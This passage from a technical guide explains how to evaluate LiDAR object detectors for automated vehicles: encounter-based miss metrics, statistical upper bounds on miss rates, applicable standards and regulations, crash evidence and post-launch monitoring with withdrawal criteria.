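The natural unit of analysis inside this zone is the encounter, which starts when a road user enters the zone and ends when they leave it. For each encounter, the tester records the distance at which the tracker confirmed the object and the longest gap in detection afterwards. Even a short gap can be dangerous, though it may have little effect on recall. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 5.6 m during a gap of four scans. If it would otherwise have stopped just in front of a pedestrian, it instead hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

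The position of the box also matters, and published measures differ in which errors they penalise most. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* separates safe from unsafe detection errors and replaces IoU with the average displacement of a box's four corners. For the earlier example of a 3.9 × 1.6 m box around a 4.7 × 2.1 m car, the average displacement is 0.56 m when the nearest corners coincide and 0.47 m when the centres coincide. This measure therefore gives a better score to the centred box, whose rear edge is 40 cm too far from a vehicle following the car, while the closer-surfaces score favours the box with the correct near sides.

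*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a third rule, USC, which requires the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle. The small box fails in both positions because part of the car sticks out, while a Waymo-sized box centred on a Karlsruhe car passes. The rule therefore penalises a detector trained on small cars and used on large ones more than the reverse. That is reasonable for avoiding collisions, but the rule does not account for the unnecessary stops that oversized boxes cause. Unlike for most perception measures, the researchers checked USC against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where detection errors change how the simulated vehicle drives.

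Other measures combine several kinds of error into one number. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes the time a detection takes. In its four bird's-eye-view results for 3D detection and tracking, precision was 0.50, 0.32, 0.43 and 0.52, and the safety scores were 0.47, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.58. Both measures rank the four results in the same order, but the first and third differ by 0.07 in precision and by 0.28 in safety score. *EPSM* (2025) weights object errors by how critical they are and how severe a collision would be, and adds errors in lane detection. Both papers warn that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle. A single number also makes it hard to see whether cyclists or parked vans caused a low score, so it should only supplement the encounter results.

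The most direct measure is how the detector's errors change the planned path. The team runs the planning software twice on each recorded encounter, once with the labelled boxes and once with the detector's, and compares when the vehicle would brake and how much room it would leave. This shows which errors matter to this vehicle. The result depends on the planner, though. If a new version passes parked cars more closely, a width error that was harmless can become dangerous.

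### How many encounters without a miss

When misses are too rare for the sample-size formula, the tester can calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1%. One miss in those 3,000 encounters raises the bound to 0.16% (4.74 / 3,000), and the team then needs about 4,740 encounters in total, with no further misses, to get back to 0.1%. The team should fix the number of encounters in advance, because if it keeps testing until the result looks good, it no longer has 95% confidence in the bound.

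At a miss rate of 0.1%, a vehicle that has 200 encounters a day would miss someone about every five days. To show at the same confidence that it misses at most one person a year, the team would need 219,000 encounters without a miss, or three years of driving at that rate. Few projects can do this for one detector at one site, so most have to rely partly on other protection, such as a radar that detects obstacles separately, lower speeds or a safety driver. A second sensor helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because heavy rain or a parked van can hide the same person from both.

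The bound applies to independent encounters, not to successive scans of the same person. A pedestrian who stays in the zone for 3 s appears in 30 scans, so 3,000 scans may contain only 100 encounters, which gives a bound of 3%.

Correlation between encounters on the same drive weakens the bound too. If it increases the variance fivefold, as in the earlier example, 3,000 encounters are equivalent to only 600 independent ones, and the bound is 0.5%. The team can also count whole drives. If none of 35 drives contains a miss, the team can conclude only that fewer than about 8% of such drives would contain one. These bounds apply only to conditions included in the test, so 3,000 encounters with pedestrians can't be used to bound the miss rate for cyclists.

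### What standards and regulations ask for

No current standard sets a pass mark for these numbers. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses cyclists because its source data contained too few. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers machine learning in road vehicles and calls for data that represent the intended conditions of use. UL 4600, an American standard, is built around a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is sufficiently safe. If that argument relies on tests in Karlsruhe with a 64-beam scanner, the developer has to revisit it when the city or scanner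 changes.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation puts most of the burden on the manufacturer, which sets the ODD and the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer must also describe the sensors and their installation, and report the uncertainty of its results. The regulation lists missed detections as a hazard to control and sensor wear as something to manage over the vehicle's lifetime. Two vehicles count as the same type only if they do not differ in features that significantly influence the automated driving system's performance. Mounting the same scanner on a much taller van could therefore require a new approval, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

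The rules for automated valet parking are more concrete. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the manufacturer to state the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Testers then place an object of that size in the vehicle's path, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and on the flat just below it. The ramp changes the road's position relative to the sensor, so the ramp tests should expose a detector that depends on a fixed sensor height and tilt. The operating manual must also contain a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD).

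UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. These are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel technical regulation for countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected them to enter into force after about a month, but Regulation 185 was still pending in early December 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

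According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers have to explain how they apply that comparison. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to the US road safety agency NHTSA, says the comparison is not enough without objective criteria and asks for independent assessment. In its 2024 survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles.

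Rules for changes of site and software are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal from the engineering association SAE to clarify the safety-case requirements when the area of operation changes. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises papers from October 2026. A Dutch paper proposes regulating AI through the developer's processes, including change control, so that each model update does not need a new approval. A British paper considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle to avoid repeated assessments, while keeping validation in vehicles. The evidence on transfer supports keeping validation in vehicles. It is also a reason for caution about the Dutch proposal, because fine-tuning on only ten scans can ruin a detector's accuracy at its original site.

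The timetable differs elsewhere. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. The United States still relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the parallel agreement begins its own process for adopting all or part of the UN text.

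### What operators and crash reports reveal

Operators' public data help little in judging a detector. Waymo, for example, publishes crash rates by city and compares them with human drivers' rates. These rates reflect the performance of a whole vehicle with cameras, radar and several LiDARs, and do not show how the detector's recall changed in a new city or with a new generation of sensors.

No public investigation appears to have traced a crash to a LiDAR detector's poor transfer to a new site or sensor, but this is weak evidence that no such crash has happened. For events such as collisions, the EU's 2022 regulation requires the vehicle to store the type of event, the reason, the time, the position and the software version, but not the point cloud or the detector's boxes. Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to include whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain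 (ODD) and whether a relevant system failed. This information might still not reveal the cause, because a badly matched detector can miss a pedestrian inside the ODD while every component works as designed.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows why detecting objects in single scans is not enough. An Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path, because it kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time. A domain gap did not cause this failure, but a detector whose classifications keep changing at a new site could create the same problem for the tracking software.

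### Monitoring after launch

The first thing to watch is the number of points the sensor returns. The team can park each vehicle at the same spot every morning, count the points on a fixed board and compare their intensity with the values from the approval test. Counting points inside detected boxes is a poor substitute because the average leaves out objects the detector misses. If dirt or wear removes 30% of the points, an object has to be 16% closer to return as many as before. A detector that worked up to 35 m would then reach only about 29 m, just short of the range needed at 50 km/h. Rain has a similar effect. Richter and colleagues report that their first experiments with weather resembled their results for sparser sensors.

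The team cannot detect a new kind of scooter or a change in how people cross the road from point counts alone, so it also has to label some recordings from normal service. It needs random samples to estimate the miss rate. The selection method of Winter and colleagues finds unusual scans worth adding to the training data, but a miss rate computed from those scans would not represent ordinary traffic. Annotators can save time by labelling only the road users inside the stopping zone.

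Software can find some of the detector's misses without labels by searching each day's recordings for tracks that start late and for objects that the camera or radar found and the LiDAR detector did not. For example, if a pedestrian's track begins only 12 m ahead on an open road, the detector almost certainly missed that person in earlier scans.

Near misses are another warning sign. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested two indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision with 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the vehicle computes these indicators from its own detections, it will not record a near miss with a cyclist it failed to detect, so the team should compute them from a second sensor or from labelled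 samples. The team should also divide the number of near misses by the distance driven.

The conditions for withdrawing the detector should be written down before launch. The figures below are examples for a shuttle that drives at 50 km/h and passed its test with a bound of 0.1%.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| The fixed board returns 15% fewer points | Clean the sensor and measure again before driving |
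| It still returns 30% fewer points after cleaning | Take the vehicle out of service |
| A track starts inside the zone with nothing hiding the road user | Review the recording the same day and lower the speed until the cause is known |
| Three misses in 500 sampled encounters | Withdraw the detector at the site |
| New firmware, sensor position or detector weights without a retest | Do not start the trip |

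If the true miss rate were 0.1%, only about one in 70 samples of 500 independent encounters would contain three or more misses. A single miss is weak evidence about the rate, but it can reveal a dangerous fault, so someone has to examine every miss. That person should have the authority to stop the service without first asking the people who depend on its revenue.
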